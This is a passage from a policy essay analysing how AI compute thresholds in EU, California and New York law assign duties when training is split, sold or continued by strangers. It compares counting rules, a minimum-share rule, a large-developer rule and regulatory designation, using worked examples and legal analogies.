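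Responsibility is harder to assign when no company like Prime Intellect organizes the run. Suppose unknown programmers publish software that lets strangers train a model together from random weights. Over about three months, 3,000 people each run one modern chip and contribute 4 × 10^21 FLOP, totaling 1.2 × 10^25. The software selects the data by a fixed rule, and every participant ends up with the final weights.

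This model is above the EU's threshold, but it is hard to find anyone who should have notified the Commission. The programmers did not plan a total amount of compute, because they could not know how many people would join. The participants might together be a "collaborative" in the Commission's sense, but they have no coordinator. If they only share the file among themselves and sell nothing, they may not be engaged in a commercial activity, in which case nobody has placed the model on the market. The Act also exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, which might cover some projects like this one.

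Suppose a company then puts the model into a paid app. Under the Commission's rule on integrated models, the app company is the provider only if the upstream developer has excluded the EU. This model has no identifiable upstream developer. The Commission could reasonably treat the app company as the provider, but it would be extending its own rule.

The American laws would be even harder to apply. The model would pass 10^26 operations only if more than 25,000 participants of this size took part, each using just 4 × 10^21. New York could treat them as one group acting in concert, and so as one frontier developer. But its attorney general can seek penalties under the Act only from large frontier developers, and a group of volunteers is unlikely to have revenue of $500 million.

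### Weights, money or the decision to release

A legislator who wanted one principle for all these cases could assign responsibility to whoever holds the weights, whoever paid for the compute, or whoever decided to release the model. The table shows who would be responsible under each principle.

| Event | Holder of the weights | Payer for the compute | Whoever decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
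| A contractor trains a model for a client | The contractor, then the client | The client | The client |
| A start-up sells a half-trained checkpoint | The buyer, and the start-up if it keeps a copy | The start-up and the buyer, half each | The buyer |
| A company buys a finished model and launches it | The buyer | The seller | The buyer |
| A developer publishes its weights | Everyone who downloads them | The developer | The developer |
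| A thief publishes stolen weights | The victim, the thief and everyone who downloads them | The victim | The thief |
| Volunteers train a model with no coordinator | Every volunteer | Every volunteer | Possibly nobody |

The main argument for making responsibility follow the weights is that only someone who holds them can protect them. This is convincing while few people have a copy. A contractor with a client's unreleased model, or the buyer of a private checkpoint, should have to guard it even if they never release anything. After an open release, the principle would make thousands of people responsible for identical files that none of them can withdraw. It would also cover INTELLECT-2's contributors, who had to download the weights to help.

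Holding whoever pays for the training responsible is more useful before a model exists. The EU expects notification before the large pretraining run, when there are no weights to hold and no release to decide on, but somebody has already reserved the chips. Payments also leave records that a regulator can compare with those of the companies that rent out the chips. After a sale, though, this approach makes the wrong party responsible, because the seller has paid for the training but can no longer test the model or stop its release. It can also be hard to tell who paid when a project runs on grants, free cloud credits or volunteers' own machines.

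Holding the company that decides to release a model responsible comes closest to the EU's definition. That company exposes the public to the model and could still have held it back, and this rule gives the same sensible answer in most of the sales and contracts above. However, some models cause harm without being released. The Commission partly allows for this by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) discusses a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to OpenAI, that model had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

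No single principle fits every duty, so it makes more sense to divide the duties. The company that releases a model, or uses it in a way that affects outsiders, should test it, document it and report incidents. Anyone who holds unreleased weights above the threshold should secure them and report their loss. Whoever pays for a large run should give notice of it, keep the compute records, and hand those records over with the weights in any sale. This is more complicated than having a single provider, and a small buyer might need legal advice to learn which duties it has. But it would prevent a sale from leaving a model without a responsible company, which can happen now in New York and California.

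Still, no one would have to give notice of a training run without a coordinator, because each volunteer spends too little to be worth regulating. The first company to offer the finished model commercially would be responsible for testing it, even though the company had no part in the training and would have to estimate the compute from the model's size and any software logs.

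## Deliberate splitting of a training run

In most of the handovers described so far, the companies divided the training for ordinary reasons, such as running out of money or publishing their weights for anyone to use. A developer might also divide the training to stay below a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, which they define as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. The name comes from finance, where people "structure" a large payment by breaking it into smaller ones that banks don't have to report.

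Often only the purpose distinguishes structuring from an innocent handover. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 7 × 10^25 more. The second company may have downloaded published weights a year later without ever dealing with the first. Or the two may have agreed at the start to split a run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations because California's duties apply only to a developer that has itself used more than 10^26. In both cases the total and each company's share are the same, and on the more likely reading of California's Act neither company is a frontier developer.

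A developer may legally cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9 × 10^24 to stay out of the EU's systemic-risk class, but it ends up with a smaller model. Deliberately splitting the run gives the developer the larger model without the duties of that class.

How much a developer can gain by splitting a training run depends on the counting rule. A single provider in the EU gains nothing by splitting its own run, because the European Commission adds up compute over the model's whole lifecycle. Splitting matters more under laws that count each company's own compute separately, as California's does, or when several companies each stay below the EU's one-third threshold, as in a chain where each adds 30%.

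### Purpose

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" those reports, and the rule is now in the U.S. Code under *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The ban applies to everyone, including the customer and anyone who helps, although the duty to report falls on the bank. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

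The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. When casino staff told him about the reporting rules, he bought cashier's checks at several local banks, each for under $10,000. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but the Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause covered only people who broke the law "willfully", so prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the transactions to avoid the reports was illegal.

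The majority did not think structuring was always sinister. It gave the example of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might make small deposits because they fear burglars will learn about their money.

Congress responded in September 1994 by removing the willfulness requirement for structuring, so prosecutors now need to prove only the purpose of evading the report. Prosecutors still had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived manual for prosecutors. People already convicted also began to challenge their convictions. Anyone drafting a rule on compute structuring would also have to decide what a regulator must prove, and each additional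 element requires its own evidence.

A purpose test works well when the documents are clear. If emails show that the two companies in the example split the training equally to keep each other below 10^26, a rule like the current American one would cover both, whether or not they knew the arrangement was illegal. The test is hard to apply when motives are mixed. Suppose the company that began the training had run short of chips, the other had spare ones, and a lawyer remarked that neither would be covered. Staying below the threshold would then be one reason among several, and perhaps not a decisive one. The test fails completely for strangers who build on a public model, because they had no plan to evade anything.

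Deliberate splitting would probably be harder to prove for compute than for cash. Someone who deposits $9,500 every week for a year leaves 52 transactions as evidence, while a company may hand over a checkpoint only once, usually with a plausible business reason. A total just below the threshold is weak evidence, since stopping early is lawful and the Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate only to within 30%.

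### A fixed period

American bank rules also include a test that doesn't depend on purpose. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a provision in the online edition of federal regulations, a bank treats several cash transactions across all its branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule is easy to apply but narrow, and the structuring offence exists for cases it misses. It would probably not have caught Ratzlaf, since each bank knew only about its own check, or the business owner, whose deposits were on different days.

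EU merger control combines split deals over a much longer period. Companies must notify the Commission of a merger or takeover if their sales are large enough. The main test requires combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and EU sales above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. When a company sells only part of its business, only that part's sales count on the seller's side, so a seller could stay below these thresholds by selling a business in slices. To prevent this, the Merger Regulation treats such deals between the same parties within two years as one deal, dated to the last of them (European Commission, 2021).

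Suppose a large buyer takes over a business with EU sales of €300 million in two halves, 18 months apart. Each half has sales of €150 million, which is below the main test's €250 million, but the rule adds the halves together and counts €300 million. The European Commission (2008) explains in its guidance on the regulation that the rule exists to stop companies from splitting a deal to avoid the Commission's review. An official needs only the dates and the parties' names to apply the rule. The companies' motive doesn't matter, nor does whether the two halves are in the same industry.

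A similar rule would work for a privately sold checkpoint. If a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to a company that adds 5 × 10^25 eight months later, a two-year rule would treat this as one run of 1.1 × 10^26. The buyer has to file the notification in a takeover, and it would be the natural choice here too because it has the finished model.

The same rule fails for public models, because a company can download published weights without making a deal with their developer, and the two are then not "the same parties" in any useful sense. If that condition were removed, the rule would count all training done on the same weights within two years, whoever did it. A university group that spent an afternoon fine-tuning a public model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then be responsible for the whole total.

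Even with the condition, a fixed period covers some companies that never thought about the threshold, such as a start-up that runs out of money and the competitor that buys its half-trained model. How unfair this is depends on the consequences. Five years in prison would be absurd, but a duty to test and document a model above the threshold is much easier to defend, since a single company that trained the same model would have had the same duty.

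Companies can also wait until the period ends. Waiting would hurt an AI developer more than, say, the owner of a chain of shops. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, as the research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests, a competitor starting two years later could match the old model with about a sixth of the compute. Some companies might still wait and accept a less competitive model.

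A compute rule would need one change from the merger rule. It should use the time period to decide which companies' work to count together, but not to exclude earlier parts of a model's training. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, adds 2 × 10^23 every month, and has to count only the compute of the past 24 months. Two years after pretraining, the count is 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP. A month later, pretraining falls outside the period and the count drops to 4.8 × 10^24, although the model still retains what it learned in pretraining.

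### Common control or a common plan

When the Commission calculates a company's sales under merger law, it also adds those of its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies. A company usually counts as a parent if it holds more than half of another's capital or votes. A similar rule for compute would cover sister companies that can each stay below California's threshold.

Companies with different owners can still follow one plan. The European Commission treats several deals as a single merger if none of them would have happened without the others and the same company ends up in control. It took this test from *Cementbouw*, a 2006 judgment of the EU's Court of First Instance. The best evidence is a contract that makes each deal conditional on the other, but statements by the companies or contracts signed at the same time can also help. If a company would have gone ahead with one deal without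 the other, the Commission assesses them separately.

This test would work for training compute when an investor hires one laboratory to pretrain a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another to continue training it with 6 × 10^25 more, under contracts that depend on each other. The investor receives the finished weights, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is part of one plan. A regulator wouldn't have to show that anyone had the threshold in mind.

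The test fails when a laboratory publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a company it has never heard of trains the model further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company's training depended on the laboratory's, but the laboratory would have trained its model anyway. Because the dependence is one-way, there is no common plan, and the resulting model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP remains in the gap left by the EU's one-third rule.

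Evidence other than contracts can also show a common plan. EU law requires governments to assess the environmental effects of large construction projects before approving them. The city of Madrid divided the reconstruction of its ring road into 15 projects, and only one of them exceeded five kilometres, the length at which regional rules required an assessment. The city denied that it had meant to avoid the EU rules. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) did not need to decide whether this was true. It held that nobody can get round the purpose of the law by splitting a project, and told the Spanish court to consider whether the works belonged together because of how close they were to each other, how similar they were and how they affected one another.

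A regulator could look for comparable signs in training, such as a shared technical plan, the same engineers on both sides of a handover, or a buyer that had already prepared data for the next stage. These signs would often be easier to prove than a motive, but relying on them would give a judge more discretion than a two-year rule would.

Such judgments can also come too late. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, a campaign group's report on the ruling, pointed out that the road was almost complete. A dispute over a training run could easily outlast the model's commercial life, and by then the EU's early notification requirement would no longer serve its purpose.

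### Strangers who reach the total together

The closest legal parallel to strangers building on a public model is an Irish rule on planting forests. Ireland required an environmental assessment for new planting only above 70 hectares. To prevent splitting, it counted any neighbouring land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years towards that threshold. Because the rule counted only planting by or for the same applicant, five neighbours who planted 60 hectares each could still cover 300 hectares without an assessment.

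In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the CJEU held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting size limits without ensuring that splitting could not defeat the law's purpose. The Court mentioned planting by different developers who each stayed below the limit. Ireland argued that nobody had proved any abuse, but the Court replied that the wording of the rules was defective, so the Commission did not have to wait for harm. The Court also noted that even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. A small amount of further training on an already very capable model may deserve attention for a similar reason.

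Environmental law therefore looks at the combined effect of separate projects, whatever the relationship or motives of the people behind them. For AI, the equivalent is to add up the compute behind the final weights. But a landowner may need permission before starting, and an official can inspect the neighbours' trees, whereas nobody needs a permit to fine-tune a downloaded model, and the company doing it may not know how much compute the original took. The judgment was also against Ireland, not the landowners. It gives legislators a reason to close a gap, but it doesn't show that the last party to contribute should carry the whole burden.

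Ireland's experience also shows that changing the rules is not enough. The government amended its legislation after the 1999 judgment, but in June 2026 the Commission decided to take Ireland back to court over peat-cutting without assessments, especially on sites below 50 hectares. The Commission complained that local authorities were not enforcing the law (Law Society of Ireland, *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting*, 2026). An AI regulator would also have difficulty enforcing its rules if it received no information about training below the threshold.

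### What AI laws say about splitting

None of the AI statutes in the EU, California and New York appears to make it an offence to split a training run to avoid a threshold, as American banking law does for cash transactions. Nor does any appear to set a fixed period within which separate runs are counted together, as merger law does for deals. Bills pending in late 2026 may differ. The existing laws' rules for adding compute together still make some splitting pointless, whatever its purpose.

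*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run. If a statute did not specify which training to count, a developer could in good faith leave out a large second stage.

The EU's cumulative count is the broadest of these rules. California's definition of a frontier model also adds up successive stages of training, but its separate test for developers removes much of the benefit of doing so. New York's rule is the closest to a common-plan test. It treats people acting in concert as one person, so two companies that secretly shared a run could count as one developer. Courts will have to decide how much coordination the rule requires, but it would almost certainly not cover strangers who merely use the same public weights.

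The nearest thing to a purpose test was the provision on affiliated companies that New York's legislature dropped, but it concerned penalties, not compute.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 also covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would gain less from splitting a training run under such a rule, because the regulator could look at the resulting model's performance. But the regulator would also have had to predict how well a model should perform. The final bill used fixed amounts of compute and money instead.

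## Combined definitions compared on the same cases

Lineage accounting and per-actor accounting each have one serious fault. Pure lineage accounting gives a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP the duties of a laboratory. Pure per-actor accounting lets several companies take turns training a model far past 10^25 FLOP without any of them having duties. A legislator can combine the two methods by using the lineage total to decide whether the law covers a model and something else to decide who must comply. A legislator could also regulate large AI companies, whatever models they make.

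### Four combined rules

In statute-like wording, with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, four such rules might read as follows.

1. Minimum share: "This Act covers a model if its lineage total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Whoever produced the model owes the duties of this Act, unless its own training used no more than 20% of the compute behind the weights it received from others."
2. Last release: "This Act covers a model if its lineage total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The last developer to release the model owes all the duties of this Act."
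3. Common plan: "A developer owes the duties of this Act for a model if it used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must count as its own any earlier training of the model by its affiliates or by others who share its plan to produce the model."
4. Large developer: "A company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in this one, owes the duties of this Act for all its AI development."

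The minimum-share rule resembles EU law, except that the EU's indicative share is one third. The common-plan rule is roughly California's test for developers with an added clause to prevent splitting. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar clause, defining a developer so that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. This would stop partners who had a contract from passing a model between them through published checkpoints. The large-developer rule adapts sample wording for legislators from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

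### Six cases

The table applies these rules and the two pure methods to six cases with invented figures. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10. Each cell shows whether the law applies to the finished model and, if so, who has the duties. "Large" means above the $1 billion line. The laboratory that trained the hobbyist's starting model has duties for its own version under every rule except possibly the large-developer rule.

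| Case | Pure lineage | Pure per-actor | Minimum share (20%) | Last release | Common plan | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm pauses at 6, then adds 6 (total 12) | Yes, the firm | Yes, the firm | Yes, the firm | Yes, the firm | Yes, the firm | Only if the firm is large |
| A stranger adds 2 to a public model of 9 (total 11) | Yes, the stranger | No | Yes, the stranger | Yes, the stranger | No | Only if the stranger is large |
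| Four companies in turn each add 30% to a public model of 9 (total 25.7) | Yes, all four | No | Yes, all four | Yes, each one that releases its version | No, unless they share a plan | Only the large ones |
| Two companies each add 3 to a public base of 6, and an outsider merges the results (total 12) | Yes, the outsider | No | No | Yes, the outsider | No | Only if the outsider is large |
| A hobbyist fine-tunes a public model of 50 for a day and uploads the result | Yes, the hobbyist | No | No | Yes, the hobbyist | No | No |
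| A start-up sells a checkpoint at 9 of a planned 15, and the buyer adds the other 6 | Yes, the buyer | No | Yes, the buyer | Yes, the buyer | Only if the buyer shares the start-up's plan | Only if the buyer is large |

The pause is the easy case. Every rule that counts compute gives the same answer, because the firm did all the training itself.

The rules give different answers for the stranger, and it is hard to say which is right without knowing what the stranger did with its 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trained on more ordinary text, the Chinchilla relationship suggests that the new model's prediction error is at most about 3% lower than the public model's. Full systemic-risk duties seem excessive for such a small improvement. Reinforcement learning could change the model much more. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48%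 on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77%, although the extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before answering. Even so, the common-plan rule would miss a stranger who did the same thing to a public model, which would be a serious mistake.

The chain is the worst miss in the table, because under pure per-actor accounting nobody has to test the last company's model, which took more than two and a half times the threshold to train. The common-plan rule gives the same result if the companies acted independently. If the four had agreed on the sequence, each would have to count the earlier companies' work, and the third would cross the threshold with a count of 10.8. The minimum-share rule covers all four companies, but it imposes four sets of duties for four related models. Under the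 last-release rule, only the fourth company has duties if the first three hand their versions on privately, but those three hold weights above the threshold and have no legal duty to protect them.

The minimum-share rule does not cover the merge, because the outsider did no training of its own. This may not matter much for a simple average of two related models, since such averages have gained only a few points in tests, but networks that join separately trained experts have gained more. A legislator could count the smaller parent's unique training as an addition to the larger parent. The outsider's share would then be 3 out of 9, or 33%, and the law would apply to the outsider, as well as to a student who averaged the same two files at home.

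Pure lineage accounting and the last-release rule wrongly cover the hobbyist, because both count the whole lineage and neither exempts small additions. One day's training on one chip adds less than a millionth of the original compute, and the hobbyist has neither the money nor the equipment for a systemic-risk assessment. The last-release rule would also let a laboratory train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then have a small partner fine-tune it for an hour and release it. The partner would have all the duties for that version and the laboratory none. Under the minimum-share rule, the laboratory would still be responsible for the model it produced, and the partner would be exempt.

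The sale is a hard case for the common-plan rule. The start-up intended to train to 15 by itself, and the buyer appeared only when the start-up ran out of money, so a court could decide that they never shared a plan, even though the buyer finished almost exactly the model that the start-up had designed. Casper and colleagues would avoid the question by counting whatever a developer buys. If the common-plan rule also counted the training behind weights that a developer acquired privately, the buyer's count would be 15 regardless of what anyone had intended.

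### Choosing the minimum share

The minimum share changes the result in two of the six cases. The stranger adds 22% of the compute already used to train the model they received, and each company in the chain adds 30%, so a minimum of 5% or 20% covers them but a minimum of one third doesn't. The firm that pauses trained the whole model itself and the buyer of the checkpoint adds 67%, so both are well above all three minimums. The hobbyist and the outsider who merges models are far below them.

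The 5% and 20% thresholds give the same results for every case in the main table, but different results for the earlier chain of three companies. Company C added 1.0 to a model of 9.5, or 11%, so it would have duties at 5% but not at 20%. The table below shows other effects of the choice of threshold, again in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| | 5% | 20% | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who adds 2 to 9 | Has duties | Has duties | No duties |
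| Four companies that each add 30% | All have duties | All have duties | No duties |
| Most that one company can add to a model of 10 without duties | 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Most that one company can add to a model of 50 without duties | 2.5 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Companies needed to double a model of 10 without duties | 15 | 4 | 3 |

Even 5% of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model is well beyond a hobbyist's reach, since it would keep 1,000 modern chips busy for about 12 days. A share of one third allows about 79 days on the same chips.

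The most awkward row is the one for a starting model of 50 (5 × 10^25 FLOP). With a minimum share of one third, a company could add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to that model without any duties, although a company that used as much compute to train a model from scratch would be well over the EU's threshold. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 instead used a fixed amount of 3 × 10^25 operations, which was 30% of the bill's main threshold. The same proportion of the EU's threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the chain, that amount would exempt the first company, which adds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and cover the other three. It would still exempt the stranger. A statute could also use the smaller of the fixed amount and the share, which would stop the exemption from growing with the size of the starting model.

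Of the three shares, 20% has some support in measurement. Erben and colleagues propose that providers need not track techniques in detail if those techniques together use less than 20% of training compute. They found that estimates based on a model's design and estimates based on its hardware differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) differs from each by about 18%, which they rounded up to 20%. This is a sensible reason to ignore small items in a total, but a weaker reason to exempt small developers, who know their own compute from their records. Uncertainty about the upstream figure makes a 5% threshold and a 20% threshold uncertain by the same proportion.

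Under the Chinchilla relationship, 5% more compute would lower prediction error by about 0.7% and 20% more would lower it by about 2.7%, so a 5% threshold would burden companies whose extra pretraining made no detectable difference. For reinforcement learning, however, even a 20% threshold may be too high. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. An outside company that gave DeepSeek's base model the same training would be right at the 20% threshold and would be exempt under a one-third rule.

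A legislator could set a lower share for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but companies would have an incentive to label reinforcement learning as pretraining. If one share applies to both, 20% seems to me the least bad of the three. It covers the stranger and chain cases and exempts companies that add a tenth. Like any plausible share, it would also exempt some of the most effective training per FLOP.

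### Regulating large developers

The large-developer rule makes most of this arithmetic unnecessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators should mainly regulate the companies at the frontier of AI development, identified by their yearly spending on research or compute. They give the $1 billion figure as an example.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute is a poor guide to capability. They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, which beat many larger leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Their other argument concerns how to count compute across a model's lineage. Suppose a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count as covered because its design came from a covered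 one, and whether the answer should change if human researchers also contributed. The same question would arise for every later model built with those designs. They think these questions have too many possible answers and that different states would choose different ones, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

Under their approach, a covered company would regularly report on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models. It would also report any major decision likely to produce a large gain in capability, whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a merge. The law would therefore not need to define where one model ends and the next begins within a single company.

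They also think some risks have little to do with any particular model. A company might fail to guard a valuable training method against theft, or it might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, in which case the danger depends partly on what else the company connects to the model. They compare AI developers with banks. A mistake in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. American law therefore regulates many financial firms by size and medicines individually.

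A threshold based on company size may also stay useful longer than one based on compute. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do. Ball had argued earlier, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that few companies will stay small to avoid a law because they generally want to grow, but that they already want to use less compute, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

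Companies could try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the tests for common control in banking, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This argument is more convincing for spending than for compute, because a company can quietly hand over a half-trained model once but would have trouble hiding a billion dollars of yearly spending.

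The main reply is that small companies can make powerful models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, cautions against generic developer-based thresholds and uses DeepSeek as its example. It notes that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as headcount, and warns that company-wide measures could cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that commented on the working group's draft, agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable for now.

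A supermarket chain with large revenue wouldn't meet a test based on AI spending, so the warning about firms in other industries has little force here. The point about DeepSeek is much harder to answer. The largest training effort in the six cases, the 5 × 10^25 FLOP behind the hobbyist's model, would cost about $35 million at the estimated $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. Staff and failed experiments would add a lot to that, but none of the cases requires a company that spends anywhere near $1 billion a year. The large-developer rule could therefore leave every model in the table without a responsible company.

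Ball and Ramakrishnan concede part of this. They write that regulating large companies might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest. They would still want special rules for the leading companies, because some risks are likely to appear there first, and they favour heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack. Their proposal is best understood as a way to choose which developers get the closest supervision, leaving the risk from smaller ones to other laws.

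California already combines compute and revenue thresholds, and most of the state's requirements apply only when a company meets both (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A California Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million after opposition to the bill. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticises the use of company-wide revenue, which need not come from AI. A large retailer that trained one frontier model would immediately count as a large developer, while an AI laboratory with revenue of $400 million would not. A retailer that only experiments with AI stays outside because the compute test also applies. However, California inherits the gaps of both approaches, since a newcomer with little revenue or a company that adds to somebody else's model can fall outside the main duties.

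Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a mixed trigger as a reasonable intermediate step. Their version would regulate all the risky activities of any company that had trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, with or without a spending test. This includes the company's internal security and its smaller models. But a regulator would again have to decide whether a company that took over a partly trained model had "trained" it.

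### Designation as a backstop

Any of these rules will miss some models, so a legislator may want to let the regulator add models individually. The European Commission can do this when a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy of training, and how widely people use the model. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

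Erben and colleagues conclude that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect. They also suggest finding candidates by looking for models that perform much better than their reported compute would predict. Such a model might have a lineage that its developer left out, or a very effective final stage of training, and would deserve a closer look in either case.

Designation is most useful for strong, well-known models that a rule fails to cover. The Commission could designate a popular network that one developer built by merging experts, or a public model that an unrelated developer greatly improved with a little reinforcement learning, even though a minimum-share rule would exempt both developers. It could also designate a small company that a large-developer rule did not cover.

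Designation is much less useful for ordinary models just above the threshold. The stranger's model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Maldonado writes that xAI's Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 in February 2025. A typical model at a tenth of that scale is unlikely to match the most advanced ones, so the Commission would have no grounds to designate it. The same is probably true of the chain's last model. Designation can't simply replace the compute that a counting rule leaves out, because the threshold covers models that have fallen behind the frontier and designation doesn't. This is a loss only if the law ought to cover those models. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26, which would exclude every case in the table, including the hobbyist's.

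Designation also comes late. If the developer has already published the weights, the regulator can impose duties but can't recall the copies.

A statute must also specify who owes the duties for a designated model. Under the minimum-share rule, a developer that adds only 10% to a public model's training compute is exempt, and the original developer had no part in the change. Without another rule, nobody would be responsible for the model if the regulator designated it. A provision such as "Whoever released a designated model owes the duties of this Act for it" would help. It would apply the last-release rule only to the few models that a regulator had examined.

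Designation also can't help people whom a rule wrongly covers. The EU has a separate procedure in which a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but the hobbyist would probably lose. The decision is based on the model, and the fine-tuned model is about as capable as the laboratory's original. Only an exemption based on what the hobbyist added would solve the problem.

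Ball and Ramakrishnan point out another problem with triggers based on dangerous capabilities. If finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it, and the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about such capabilities. The risk is smaller when the regulator or its scientific panel does the testing, but a regulator with few technical staff will still rely on developers' results.

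California has no such backstop. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on the law's definitions until June 2026, but the department can only recommend changes to them. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would keep the category closer to the current frontier. It would also give up the main advantage of using compute, because a company planning a training run couldn't know beforehand whether its model would meet the definition.
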